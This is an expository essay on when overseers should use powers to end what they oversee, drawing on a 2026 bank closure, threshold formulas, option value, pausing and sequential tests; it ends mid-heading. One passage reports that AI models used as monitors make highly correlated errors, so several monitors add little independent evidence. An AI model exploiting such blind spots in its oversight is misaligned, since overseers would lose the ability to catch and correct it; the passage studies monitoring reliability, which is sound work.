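# When an Overseer Should Be Willing to Destroy What It Oversees

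## What it means to hold the power to end an organization

Some overseers can end the organizations they oversee. Bank supervisors can close banks, and courts can dissolve charities. On the evening of Friday 27 November 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the US agency that licenses and supervises federally chartered banks, closed United Fidelity Bank of Evansville, Indiana. The OCC had found the bank "in an unsafe or unsound condition to transact business" and likely to be unable to pay what it owed, as Percival reported in *United Fidelity Shut In Biggest Bank Failure in Years* (2026). Another lender, First Citizens, took over the 22 branches and planned to start reopening them the next morning.

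*How United Fidelity's affordable-housing bet became 2026's biggest bank failure* (Lin, 2026) describes how the OCC had been worried about the bank for three years. In October 2023 the OCC issued a consent order, which bound the bank to corrections it had agreed to make, because of weak lending practices and risk management. At the end of June 2026 United Fidelity, with $5.9 billion in assets, still reported only $16.7 million of problem loans. By the end of September it had stopped counting interest on $2.14 billion of its apartment-building loans, nearly 80% of them, because it doubted that the borrowers would repay. On 29 September the OCC classed the bank as "critically undercapitalized", meaning that the owners' own money in it had shrunk to 2% of its assets or less, and closed it 59 days later.

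An overseer is a person or body that watches an organization or system and may intervene in it. Examples include the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and an engineer who monitors an AI system and can switch it off. A termination power is the overseer's authority to take an action that ends the organization or system, or is likely to. It therefore includes some actions that don't end an organization directly. For example, a trustee for a company's bondholders who demands immediate repayment of the whole debt does not dissolve the company, but a company that cannot pay will often not survive the demand.

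Overseers act on signals, which can mislead them in either direction. A false alarm indicates serious trouble at a sound organization, as when an examiner marks a batch of loans as bad and the borrowers then repay every one. A miss occurs when the trouble is real but no signal appears or no one acts. United Fidelity's June figures look like a miss, since it is hard to believe that more than $2 billion of loans went bad in one summer. This is an inference, because the regulators have not explained why the damage surfaced in a single quarter.

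Forbearance means leaving a failing institution open when the overseer could close it. A supervisor who knows that a bank's capital is gone, and gives the owners another year to find a buyer, is forbearing. Whether that is wise depends on whether a buyer turns up. Outsiders often allege forbearance but seldom have the facts to establish it. When the Kansas Office of the State Bank Commissioner (2026) closed Small Business Bank of Lenexa in July, it said that the bank had been in financial difficulty for several years under strict supervision. That length of time may suggest forbearance, but financial difficulty alone does not give a regulator the legal power to close a bank, and the Kansas office did not say when it gained that power.

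A counterparty is anyone who deals with the overseen body and can leave or change terms, such as a depositor, lender, employee or customer. The city of Carmel, Indiana, kept much of its money at United Fidelity. After the consent order became known, the mayor's financial advisers told her that the city's money was fully insured and not at risk, according to the local newspaper Current (*Pedcor-owned United Fidelity Bank taking steps to address unsafe or unsound practices*, 2024). The city still invited offers from other banks, which the mayor pointed out it had not done since 2016, and by September 2024 it had moved more than $40 million out. That is less than 1% of the $5.4 billion in deposits that United Fidelity held two years later, so Carmel did not bring the bank down. Moving the money was still sensible for a depositor, because changing banks takes some staff time but avoids having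 to trust that the advisers are right.

### Removal, suspension and termination

People who say that a regulator "stepped in", or that a board "pulled the plug", may mean any of three different acts.

Removal changes who runs the organization but leaves its licence, contracts, debts and staff in place. US banking law has an elaborate version of this called conservatorship, in which the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, takes charge of a bank that stays open. The aim, according to the FDIC's *Depository Institution Resolutions Handbook*, is to return the bank to sound and solvent operation. Conservatorship is rare. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) has never appointed the FDIC as conservator of a bank, and a supervisor that Congress has since abolished did so twice.

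Suspension stops an organization's activities but leaves the organization intact, so that it can start again. Suspension can be partial. In September 2026 the OCC restricted United Fidelity's new commercial lending and deposit growth while the bank was still open.

Termination ends the organization itself. *Bank Resolutions and Receiverships*, a chapter of the FDIC's history of the 2008–2013 crisis, sets out the fixed order of steps for ending a failed American bank, a process called resolution. The authority that chartered the bank revokes its charter, closes it and appoints the FDIC as receiver to wind up its affairs. The FDIC then transfers to a buyer whatever the buyer has agreed to take, so much of the bank's activity may continue. Georgia's regulator closed Community Bank and Trust – West Georgia on Friday 1 May 2026, and its three branches were due to open on Monday as branches of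 Anchor Bank, according to the FDIC's *Anchor Bank Assumes Insured Deposits of Community Bank and Trust* (2026). The closure ended the bank as a legal body, along with its board and its owners' control.

Removing an organization's leader can end the organization, even though removal is on paper the mild measure and the natural choice for an overseer who wants to avoid drastic action. Suppose a sound bank has $100 million in deposits, of which it keeps $15 million in cash and has lent out the rest. Its supervisor removes the chief executive for sloppy record-keeping. Depositors cannot inspect the records. They see only that an official who knows more than they do has acted against the person in charge, as they would if the bank were about to fail. If they try to withdraw $16 million, the bank cannot pay, although all its loans are good. Inability to meet withdrawals is one of the usual grounds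 for closing a bank, so the supervisor ends up closing this one for a reason that did not exist when it removed the executive.

That sequence can happen without anyone wanting the bank to close. Each depositor who leaves makes it more dangerous for the others to stay. Lenders or employees can set off the same spiral, as happened at OpenAI in November 2023, when the board dismissed the chief executive and most of the staff threatened to leave. Carpenter and Contino (2023), in *Financial Institution Insolvency and the Federal Response to the Regional Bank Failures*, note that the OCC may appoint a receiver for a national bank whose board has fewer than five members. An overseer who removes a bad board can therefore also create a legal ground for closing the bank.

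Suspending an organization can also end it, though more slowly, because rent and wages still fall due after income stops. This happens quickly to a bank, because its depositors mainly want to be able to withdraw their money. More than 9,000 American financial institutions suspended operations between 1929 and 1933, with large losses to depositors.

Bank regulators prepare closures in secret because they understand the danger of acting publicly. The FDIC offers a failing bank to possible buyers under confidentiality agreements and, when time allows, works out its plan with the bank's regulator before the public learns of the bank's trouble. Most other overseers have no such process. A charity regulator or company board that removes a leader generally has to do so publicly, with no buyer waiting.

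### How a termination power differs from a fine

A fine takes money from an organization but lets it keep operating. If the regulator was wrong, a court can order the money returned, perhaps with interest, which puts the organization roughly where it would have been. Nobody can reverse a bank closure this way. Within days, a buyer may own the bank's loans and hold its deposits. The FDIC, as receiver, may cancel contracts it finds burdensome, typically within 180 days. Even if a judge later concluded that the bank had been sound, its owners could not get it back.

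American law makes closing a bank even more final. Carpenter and Contino explain that officials may seize a failing bank without notice or a hearing, and that courts generally do not review the OCC's decision to appoint a receiver. Courts also do not review the FDIC's decisions as receiver, except in limited circumstances. The case for these rules is that officials must act quickly, because depositors would drain the bank during a long public hearing on whether it was failing. But the rules also mean that any correction has to come before the closing date. The FDIC stops the process if the bank raises capital or finds a purchaser by then, and its crisis history records that failing banks sometimes find a way to survive and avoid a planned closing.

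Regulators also cannot fit a closure to the offence, as they can a fine. In July 2026 the OCC (2026) appointed a receiver for Kentland Federal Savings and Loan, an Indiana institution with about $3.7 million in assets, after finding that unsafe practices had drained its assets and losses had used up its capital. United Fidelity was some 1,600 times as large, but the act was the same because a supervisor cannot revoke part of a charter. It can impose milder measures, as the OCC did for three years at United Fidelity, but it has no option between the harshest of those and closure.

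Closing a bank also harms bystanders. The owners of a failed bank are paid last from whatever the receiver recovers, which is roughly the effect a fine is meant to have. But general creditors, such as a supplier with an unpaid invoice, typically lose everything the bank owed them. Depositors with more than the insured limit, generally $250,000, may lose part of the excess if the buyer takes only the insured deposits. Suspicion also spreads to other banks. After United Fidelity closed, attention turned to other regional lenders with money in apartment buildings, as Cameron reported in *United Fidelity Bank Collapse* (2026). The FDIC expects the failure to cost its insurance fund $1.83 billion. Most of that fund comes from premiums on insured banks, so institutions that had no part in United Fidelity's lending will bear much of the cost.

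The closure does not account for all of that $1.83 billion. Loans that borrowers will not repay are a loss whether or not anyone closes the bank, and the FDIC judges that its losses depend more on a bank's condition and the quality of the bank's assets than on how the FDIC handles the sale. The cost of the closure is only the loss it adds, which is hard to isolate even with the accounts open. First Citizens obtained a discount of about $2.6 billion on the assets it bought, which is more than the face value of all the apartment loans that United Fidelity had marked as doubtful. Some of the difference may reflect a hurried sale, and some may reflect well-founded doubt about the remaining loans, but nobody outside the deal can say how much is due to each.

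Using the power to end an organization often destroys what the overseer was appointed to protect. A court that dissolves a badly run hospice may leave the patients without a hospice. A director whose job is to guard a company's stated purpose may bring the company down to stop it from betraying that purpose, then find that nobody is left to pursue it. Closing a bank usually does less harm, because a bank supervisor is there to protect depositors and the wider system more than any single bank, and most depositors now come through a closure unharmed. The protections that make this possible were built deliberately. Congress created the FDIC in 1933, after the wave of suspensions, and deposit insurance, secret auctions and weekend handovers are all designed to protect customers when their bank closes. An overseer without similar protections faces a much worse choice than the OCC did.

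### The two complaints

Critics of overseers with this power make two complaints, which point in opposite directions.

Overseers with the power to end an organization can act too late. United Fidelity is a good example. The OCC had the bank under a consent order for three years, and the eventual loss to the insurance fund was about 31% of the bank's assets. Republic First, a bank of almost the same size that failed in 2024, was expected to cost the fund about 11% of its assets. The comparison is only suggestive, because losses on securities contributed heavily to Republic First's failure, whereas United Fidelity's trouble was its loans.

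The other complaint is that overseers act too rashly, on thin evidence and with nobody to check them. If the OCC had closed United Fidelity in February 2024, it would have been closing a profitable bank, and this would have looked like an abuse of power. The OCC already described the bank as being in "troubled condition," but the bank's spokeswoman could tell Current that it had earned about $200 million in two years, had added about $100 million in capital, and stood well above the required minimum. She could also point to repairs under way, including slower growth and new senior officers. The owners would have had almost no way to contest the closure in court. Given what was known by November 2026, the same decision looks like foresight, but the public record does not show whether it would have saved the fund a great deal of money or destroyed a bank that could still have been repaired.

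Complaints that a bank was closed too late are also easier to prove than complaints that it was closed rashly. Journalists can report what a late closure cost, but nobody can observe whether a closed bank would have recovered. This probably makes late closures seem more common relative to rash ones than they are, though it does not show that rash closures are common.

Judging between the complaints requires answering four questions about the overseer's decision. The first is how sure it must be of serious trouble before it acts, which depends on how much harm a false alarm does compared with a miss. Both can do very great harm. The second is whether to act today or wait. Waiting brings better evidence and keeps closure available for later, but it also gives the losses time to grow. The third is whether the people it oversees believe the threat, because managers who expect the overseer to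 back away from destroying what it protects have less reason to behave. The fourth is who moves first. Carmel took its money out two years before the OCC closed the bank, and a manager who expects a closure may hide bad loans or gamble on a recovery before the overseer decides.

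## How sure the overseer must be

An overseer can work out how sure it must be by comparing the harm of failing to end an organization that should be ended with the harm of ending a sound one.

Let p be the probability that the organization is in serious trouble. Let L be the harm that follows if it is in trouble and the overseer leaves it running, and V the value lost if it is sound and the overseer ends it. Leaving it running costs L with probability p, which averages out at pL. Ending it costs V with probability 1 − p, which averages out at (1 − p)V. Ending it is therefore the cheaper choice when

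pL > (1 − p)V.

Adding pV to both sides gives p(V + L) > V, and dividing by V + L gives the threshold:

p > V / (V + L).

If leaving a bad organization running does nine times as much harm as ending a sound one, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, it is 50%, and if ending a sound organization is nine times as harmful, it is 90%.

Only the ratio of L to V matters. In *Burden of Proof*, a study of how strong the evidence in legal cases should be, Kaplow (2012) points out that multiplying the consequences on both sides by the same factor doesn't change which side outweighs the other. So "the stakes are too high to act on a suspicion" is a weak argument by itself, because high stakes usually make a miss worse too.

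Doctors use the same arithmetic when they decide whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) adds the option of ordering a test first. An overseer can sometimes do something similar by pausing the organization, but the formula above assumes that the overseer must either end it or leave it running.

### What one alarm is worth

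Suppose a supervisor oversees 10,000 banks, of which 1% are in serious trouble. Its screening test catches 90% of the troubled banks and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. The test therefore flags 90 of the 100 troubled banks and 495 of the 9,900 sound ones. Of the 585 flagged banks, only 90, or about 15%, are in trouble. This calculation applies Bayes' rule, which combines how common a condition is with how reliable the test for it is.

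Since 15% is above the 10% threshold, the supervisor should close all 585 banks, although about 85% of the closures will be mistakes. Assuming a loss of 1 unit for each sound bank closed and 9 for each troubled bank left open, closing the 495 sound banks loses 495 units, while leaving the 90 troubled ones open loses 810. A supervisor who still finds the closures intolerable probably doesn't believe that a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, and should revise that figure first.

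If only 0.5% of the banks are in trouble, the same test flags 45 troubled banks and about 498 sound ones. A flagged bank then has an 8% chance of being in trouble, so the supervisor should leave it open. With these costs and this test, the supervisor should close flagged banks only if more than about 0.6% of banks are in trouble, and few overseers know their base rate that precisely.

The failure rate of American banks is near that range. *Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) reports that 15% of the US commercial banks that existed between 1935 and 2023 failed. If a typical bank operated for 30 of those years, the failure rate was about 0.5% a year. But failures come in waves, and there were none in 2005 or 2006.

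A supervisor can do better than treat a bank as a random draw from all banks. Correia and colleagues also found that failures are highly predictable from published accounts, because failing banks show mounting losses and rely increasingly on expensive funding. But the supervisor still has to choose which group to compare a bank with. In early 2024 United Fidelity was under a consent order, but it was also profitable and had ample capital. Banks under consent orders and profitable banks with ample capital presumably fail at very different rates. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* notes that it affects any judgement from evidence, including how far to trust a witness.

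### Why a second alarm may add little

A second alarm can make the overseer sure enough to act if it is independent of the first. Before any alarm, the odds that a bank is in trouble are 1 to 99. The test is 18 times as likely to flag a troubled bank as a sound one (90% against 5%), so one alarm raises the odds to 18 to 99, a probability of about 15%. A second alarm from an independent test of the same quality raises them to 324 to 99, or about 77%. If the second test finds nothing, the probability falls to about 2%.

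Independence here means that when one test is wrong about a bank, the other is no more likely to be wrong. Two examiners who read the same falsified loan files don't meet that condition. Suppose the second examiner repeats the first one's conclusion half the time and judges afresh otherwise. After a first alarm, the second examiner will raise an alarm at 95% of troubled banks, but also at 52.5% of sound ones. A second alarm therefore raises the probability of trouble from 15% to only 25%.

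The supervisor would learn more from a less accurate test that fails for different reasons. Someone who visits the apartment buildings behind the loans and counts the tenants might catch only 70% of troubled banks and wrongly flag 20% of sound ones. If those errors are unrelated to the loan files, a bank flagged after the visit has a 39% probability of being troubled.

*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) shows that a set of dependent sources is worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones. In the simplest case, where the errors of every pair of sources have the same correlation r, even an unlimited number of sources is worth no more than 1/r independent ones.

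This limit is severe when the monitors are AI models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models on 568 forecasting questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, against the 0.1 to 0.3 usual among human forecasters. At 0.77, any number of models is equivalent to at most about 1.3 independent ones. If two monitors' alarms were equally correlated, the second alarm in the bank example would raise the probability from 15% to less than 19%.

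Voting doesn't remove the problem, because models often make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Better models may not help either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors overlap more among accurate models and among models from the same developer, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that mistakes became more similar as capability rose. These results come from exams and forecasts, and alarms about a misbehaving system may overlap more or less.

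### What moves the threshold

L should include harm to everyone. A bank's owners, considering only their own money, might think a miss is no worse than a false alarm, so L is 1 and the threshold is 50%. If a miss would also cause depositors, the insurance fund and other banks to lose another eight units, L is 9 and the threshold is 10%. An outside overseer can therefore be right to close a bank on evidence that would not persuade its board, even if the board is right from the owners' point of view.

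A bad organization usually does some good, which offsets part of that harm. Kaplow counts the gain from prohibiting a harmful activity as the harm to others minus the benefit to those who carry it out. A hospice that neglects some of its patients still houses the rest. If that is worth two units, L falls from 9 to 7 and the threshold rises to 12.5%.

L should exclude harm that has already happened, because ending the organization cannot undo it. If six of the nine units are already lost, L is 3 and the threshold rises to 25%. An overseer that has waited too long therefore needs stronger evidence than it did at the start. It will often have that evidence, because past harm is a good reason to think that p is high. But public anger about the past doesn't justify closing an organization that has since recovered.

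V includes only what closure destroys. If a buyer keeps the branches open and half of a sound bank's value survives, V is 0.5 and the threshold falls to about 5%. The low recovery rates that Correia and colleagues found on failed banks' assets are a poor basis for estimating V, because those banks were already failing and V concerns sound banks closed by mistake.

The overseer's own incentives may also shift the threshold. If owners will attack a supervisor for every doubtful closure, but it can blame a miss on bad luck, it may feel only a third of L. It will then wait until it is 25% sure. If the press blames it for every failure but never for a mistaken closure, it may feel only a third of V and will close banks at about 4%. Kaplow adds that a demanding standard of evidence makes it harder for officials to use their powers against political opponents. A legislature that distrusts its overseers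 may therefore want a higher threshold than the formula gives, even though this means more misses. The formula takes managers' behaviour as fixed, so the legislature would also have to consider how false alarms affect it.

### Standards of proof as cost ratios

Courts have long set thresholds of this kind, though seldom as numbers. *In re Winship* (1970) concerned a 12-year-old boy accused of stealing $112 from a pocketbook. The trial judge thought the boy had probably stolen the money, but conceded that the evidence might not prove it beyond a reasonable doubt. The U.S. Supreme Court held that this stricter standard applied. Justice Harlan agreed, and wrote that the choice of standard should reflect the "comparative social disutility" of the two possible errors.

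Harlan cited a 1968 article by John Kaplan. *The Uncertainty of Proof* presents Kaplan's rule for juries as the threshold formula, with V as the harm of convicting an innocent person and L as the harm of acquitting a guilty one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the usual readings. If convicting the innocent is nine times worse than acquitting the guilty, the jury must be 90% sure. In an ordinary civil suit, the two errors are equally bad, so anything over 50% is enough. An intermediate standard, "clear and convincing evidence", corresponds to about 75–80%, which implies that a wrong finding is three or four times as bad as wrongly refusing to make one.

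The intermediate standard applies to a power much like the overseer's. In *Santosky v. Kramer* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court required clear and convincing evidence before a state may permanently end parents' rights in their child. It reasoned that wrongly refusing to end those rights leaves the child in "an uneasy status quo", while wrongly ending them needlessly destroys a family. A bank supervisor with a threshold of 10% acts on far weaker evidence. Under the formula, this is justified only if leaving a failing bank open does much more harm than closing a sound one.

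Many lawyers and philosophers reject this reading of legal standards, and some of their objections also apply to overseers. People often take Blackstone's maxim, that it is better for ten guilty persons to escape than for one innocent to suffer, to mean that jurors should be 91% sure of guilt before convicting. DeKay (1996) showed in *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* that a 91% threshold can produce any ratio of wrongful acquittals to wrongful convictions, depending on how many defendants are guilty and how well juries can tell the guilty from the innocent. Similarly, in the bank example, the costs of the two errors are nine to one, but the supervisor closes 495 sound banks and misses 10 troubled ones, about fifty to one. So we can't tell whether an overseer's threshold was right just by counting its errors.

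A more serious objection concerns purely statistical evidence. In a well-known thought experiment, 99 of 100 prisoners in a yard kill a guard, and nobody can tell who stood aside. Any prisoner picked at random is 99% likely to be guilty, yet most people think no court should convict him on that figure alone. The owners of a flagged bank could similarly complain that the supervisor closed it for resembling other banks.

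I think the objection to relying on statistics has less force against an overseer than against a court. A conviction blames someone for a past act, while a closure is meant to prevent future harm. Kaplow treats decisions about future conduct, such as licensing, as close to medical ones, and we don't think a doctor wrongs a patient by relying on statistics. But the objection still holds in part, because if a supervisor closes every bank with many apartment loans, a careful lender gains nothing by being careful.

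Another problem arises when the law requires two findings. If a regulator is 70% sure that a bank's practices are unsafe and 70% sure that the bank cannot pay its debts, and the two are independent, the regulator is only 49% sure that both are true. A court might consider it enough that each finding is proved separately. An overseer using the formula needs the probability that the whole condition justifying closure holds, which can be lower than its confidence in any single finding.

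Tribe, in *Trial by Mathematics* (1971), objected to the arithmetic itself, because jurors given formulas may come to see their task as mechanical. Overseers run the same risk. The 15% in the bank example is less exact than it looks, because it depends on a base rate and an error rate that someone estimated and a cost ratio that someone chose.

### Tiny probabilities of enormous harm

The formula gives its strangest results when L is enormous. Suppose an overseer of biological laboratories believes that a catastrophic leak would be a billion times worse than the loss of one sound laboratory. Its threshold for closing a laboratory is then about one in a billion. If it thinks the chance of a catastrophic leak is one in a million, it should close the laboratory even if no alarm has sounded. Three clean inspections, each independent and as reliable as the bank test, would still leave the probability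 just above the threshold.

An overseer that will act on a tiny chance of a large enough catastrophe can be exploited by anyone who understands how it reasons. In Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009), an unarmed mugger persuades Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising a reward so vast that even a minute chance of receiving it is worth more than the money. Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* replaces the magical reward with small effects on humanity's long-term survival, which are harder to dismiss. A company could use the same tactic to get an overseer to close a rival, by describing a catastrophe and then a larger one if the overseer hesitated.

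Being unsure of a probability doesn't make it small. An overseer may be unable to tell whether such a probability is one in a million or one in a billion, but if the two figures are equally likely to be right, the average is about one in two million, which is still far above the threshold. Ignoring every probability below some cutoff also works badly, because small risks can add up. An overseer of 5,000 laboratories, each with an independent one-in-10,000 chance of disaster, could ignore each risk and still face a 39% chance of at least one disaster.

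*How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) offers a better reply: Pascal may dismiss the mugger's tiny chance of a great reward if keeping the wallet carries many similar chances that nobody has pointed out to him. Closing a laboratory also carries a tiny chance of catastrophe, since the laboratory might have developed the vaccine for the next pandemic, or its staff might move somewhere less careful. If that chance is q and the harm is the same size, closure is right only when p exceeds q by more than about V/L. When the danger is a bare possibility, nobody can say whether p or q is larger. The reply fails once there is real evidence of danger at a particular laboratory, even weak evidence, because p is then probably larger.

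Using the rule repeatedly raises a different worry. The bank supervisor in the earlier example can expect to see the savings over hundreds of closures. But an overseer that closes 1,000 laboratories, each with a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, will almost certainly destroy 1,000 sound laboratories without preventing a catastrophe.

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows why it is hard to say where such a rule goes wrong. A dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%, then for one that gives a hundred years with a slightly lower probability, and so on. Each swap looks good, but after 50,000 of them the ticket has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working. Anyone who refuses to end up with that ticket must either hold that at some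 point no gain, however large, justifies even a slight added risk, or deny that a series of improvements makes things better overall.

The same choice arises for harms. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, asks whether we should make significant sacrifices to reduce the chance of an extremely bad outcome very slightly. Fanaticism is the view that we should. An overseer can avoid it by capping L. If no harm counts as more than a million times V, the threshold never falls below about one in a million. But the overseer must then treat a disaster far beyond the cap as no worse than one that just reaches it, and Beckstead and Thomas doubt that extra years of bad life become less bad as they add up. Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, argues that rejecting fanaticism has its own problems, such as letting choices depend on remote events they cannot affect, including events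 in ancient Egypt. According to a summary of his *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney prefers a middle position in which some such options cannot be ranked and neither choice is irrational.

However this dispute is settled, a one-in-a-million chance that applies equally to every laboratory gives no reason to single one out, though it may be a good reason for stricter rules at all of them. To close a particular laboratory, the overseer should have evidence that would be less likely to turn up if that laboratory were safe, such as a failed inspection or a missing sample. Because L is so large, even weak evidence of this kind can justify closure.

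## Waiting, pausing and acts that cannot be undone

The threshold formula assumes that the overseer must decide now, but usually the overseer can wait. A closure cannot be undone, so closing early gives up the chance to decide later. Comparing V with L does not account for this.

*The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1982) gives the example of a canal through Everglades National Park. The government can build the canal later if it waits, but cannot restore the park after building it, so it should build only if the benefits exceed the costs by some margin.

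### What waiting is worth

Economists established this in the 1970s for all-or-nothing choices like termination. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered land that a government may preserve or develop. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. He proved that planners who replace uncertain benefits with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind risk.

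Suppose a charity regulator is thinking of dissolving a badly run hospice. Next year the hospice will do 40 units of good if its new manager is competent and 60 units of harm if not, and the two are equally likely. If the regulator had to make a final decision now, dissolving the hospice would be better, because that is worth 0 and keeping it open would do 10 units of harm on average. But if the regulator will know by the end of this year whether the manager is competent, it can wait and dissolve the hospice only if the manager is not. Waiting is worth half of 40, or 20, on average.

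If B is the uncertain value of keeping an organization open, the value of being able to wait is

E[max(B, 0)] − max(E[B], 0),

where E means the average over the possible outcomes. The first term is the average result when the overseer learns B and then chooses. The second is the result when it chooses on the average alone. For the hospice, the difference is 20 − 0. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, calls this difference option value and shows that it is never negative, since at worst the overseer can ignore what it learns. It is zero if nothing the overseer could learn would change its decision, or if it will not be free to act later.

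The size of the possible harm does not affect the value of waiting here. If an incompetent manager would do 600 units of harm next year instead of 60, waiting would still be worth 20, because the regulator would dissolve the hospice before any of it happened. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, calls a similar result a "good news principle", under which waiting is worthwhile only because of the outcomes in which the decision-maker would regret having acted.

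McDonald and Siegel calculated how large the margin should be when a project's value drifts up and down at random. An investor should wait until the project is worth k/(k − 1) times its cost, where k is the positive solution of

½s²k(k − 1) + ak = r.

Here a is the expected growth rate of the project's value, s² is the variance of that growth and r is the interest rate. If expected growth is zero and the variance equals the interest rate, k is 2, and the investor should wait until the project is worth double its cost. McDonald and Siegel also apply this analysis to scrapping a project. In that case k is the equation's negative solution, which is −1 under the same conditions, so the owner should keep the project until its value falls to half of what scrapping it would bring in.

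Those figures depend on the opportunity lasting forever and on the investor not minding risk. They also change sharply when waiting is costly. With an interest rate and variance of 2%, the required margin drops from 100% to 20% if the investor expects the project's value to shrink by 5% a year. Bernanke's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980) gives the general rule of acting only when the cost of deferring exceeds the expected value of the information gained by waiting.

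### When the harm is also irreversible

In the hospice example, waiting did no harm. Suppose instead that an incompetent manager would do 50 units of harm this year, before the regulator finds out, while a competent one would have no effect until next year. Waiting would then do 25 units of harm on average and gain only 20, so the regulator should dissolve the hospice now.

*Uncertainty in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2006) describes two irreversibilities that work in opposite directions. Money spent on preventing pollution can't be recovered if the pollution turns out to be harmless, which is a reason to wait. But pollution may stay in the air or water for decades, which is a reason to act early.

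In an example from his 2001 paper, a small change in how long the damage lasts reverses the decision. A policy with a one-off cost of $2 billion would stop emissions of 300,000 tons of a pollutant a year. Each ton does $20 of damage a year for as long as it remains, and in ten years the government will learn whether that has fallen to $10 or risen to $30. An ordinary cost-benefit comparison favours adopting the policy now, by $0.5 billion. But waiting the ten years is better by $87 million if 2% of the pollutant disappears each year, while acting at once is better by $162 million if only 1% does. If the damage could instead become $0 or $40, waiting is better even at 1%, by $341 million.

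Sims writes in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty* that in environmental policy the irreversible cost of acting often has the larger effect. That is a weak guide for overseers, whose problems vary more. A hospice can repay patients it has overcharged, but giving them the wrong drugs may do irreparable harm. Waiting is also dangerous where harm is slight up to some unknown point and then becomes catastrophic, because the overseer may find that point only by passing it.

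### Pausing as a third option

An overseer that can suspend an organization may be able to wait without letting all the harm through. Suppose that V is 100 and L is 900, the same nine-to-one ratio as before. A pause costs 10 in lost activity and reveals the truth. If the trouble is real, a tenth of the harm happens anyway. The expected costs are:

- continuing: 900p
- ending: 100(1 − p)
- pausing: 10 + 90p

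Pausing has a lower expected loss than continuing when p is above 10/810, or about 1.2%, and a lower expected loss than ending the organization when p is below 90/190, or about 47%. Without the option to pause, the overseer should end the organization when p is above 10%. At exactly 10%, the expected loss is 90 for either continuing or ending, and 19 for pausing.

The bank supervisor in the earlier example should therefore pause the 585 banks that its test flagged, instead of closing them as the threshold formula implied. With these figures, closing them all would destroy 495 sound banks, a loss of 49,500. The loss from pausing them all would be 13,950, made up of 5,850 from the pauses and 8,100 from the harm that gets through at the 90 troubled banks. The supervisor should leave the unflagged banks alone, because each has only a 0.1% chance of being in trouble.

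More generally, if a pause costs c and lets harm h through, it is the best choice when p lies between c/(L − h) and (V − c)/(V + h). This range narrows as h grows. In this example it disappears once h reaches 800, so a pause that stops less than a ninth of the harm is never the best choice.

A pause may also destroy the organization, as when suspending a bank's withdrawals sets off a run on it. If a pause were certain to do so, the loss would be that of ending the organization plus that of the pause itself. If a pause has an even chance of destroying a sound organization, its expected loss rises by 50(1 − p), and pausing is the best choice only when p is between about 7% and 29%. If the chance of destroying a sound organization is above 79%, pausing is never best.

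A pause that reveals nothing is always a mistake, because the overseer takes a loss by waiting and then faces the same decision. Most investigations reveal part of the truth. If a pause allows only the bank supervisor's imperfect test, pausing is best between about 2% and 32%.

Managers may also use the time to hide evidence. Suppose they shred some files and coach some staff, so that the same test catches only 40% of troubled banks instead of 90%. Pausing is then best only when the chance of trouble is between about 4.6% and 12.7%. A clean result would lower a 10% chance of trouble only to 6.6%, instead of to about 1%. An overseer can avoid some of this by copying the records before it announces the pause.

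### How long to keep gathering evidence

An overseer that waits or pauses still has to decide when it has seen enough. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, introduced a test that takes one observation at a time and stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough either way. After each observation, the tester calculates the likelihood ratio: the probability of the results so far if the trouble is real, divided by their probability if it is not. If α is the acceptable chance of a false alarm and β the acceptable chance of a miss, the tester

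- stops and concludes that the trouble is real if the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α,
- stops and concludes that it is not if the ratio falls to β/(1 − α),
- takes another observation otherwise.

If both chances are 5%, the limits are 19 and 1/19. In the bank example, one alarm gives a ratio of 18, just below the upper limit, and a second independent alarm raises it well above that limit. A clean result divides the ratio by 9.5, so two clean results bring it below the lower limit and clear the bank. One alarm and one clean result give a ratio of 1.9, which is between the limits, so the supervisor should test again.

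Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no test with error rates as low as those of Wald's sequential test needs fewer observations on average. In an example from *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024), deciding whether a coin is fair takes 280 tosses if the tester fixes the number in advance, but about 138 on average with Wald's test. For a continuous stream of noisy data, formulas in *The relative efficiency of sequential tests* (2026) imply that Wald's test takes about half as long as a test of fixed length when both error rates are 5%, and about 36% as long when they are 0.1%.

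Borderline cases take longer to judge. If the coin's bias is smaller than the test was designed to detect, Wald's test needs about 235 tosses on average and detects the bias only 48% of the time. An overseer should likewise expect to need more evidence, and often to miss the problem, when an organization is only slightly unsound.

Wald's limits are also approximate, because the ratio usually jumps past a limit instead of landing on it. *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* (2024) warns that the limits, although common in statistical software, guarantee neither error rate. In the bank example, a ratio of 19 doesn't justify closure, since it raises the probability of trouble only to 16%. Closure becomes better than pausing at 47%, which requires a ratio of about 89.

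### Watching for a change

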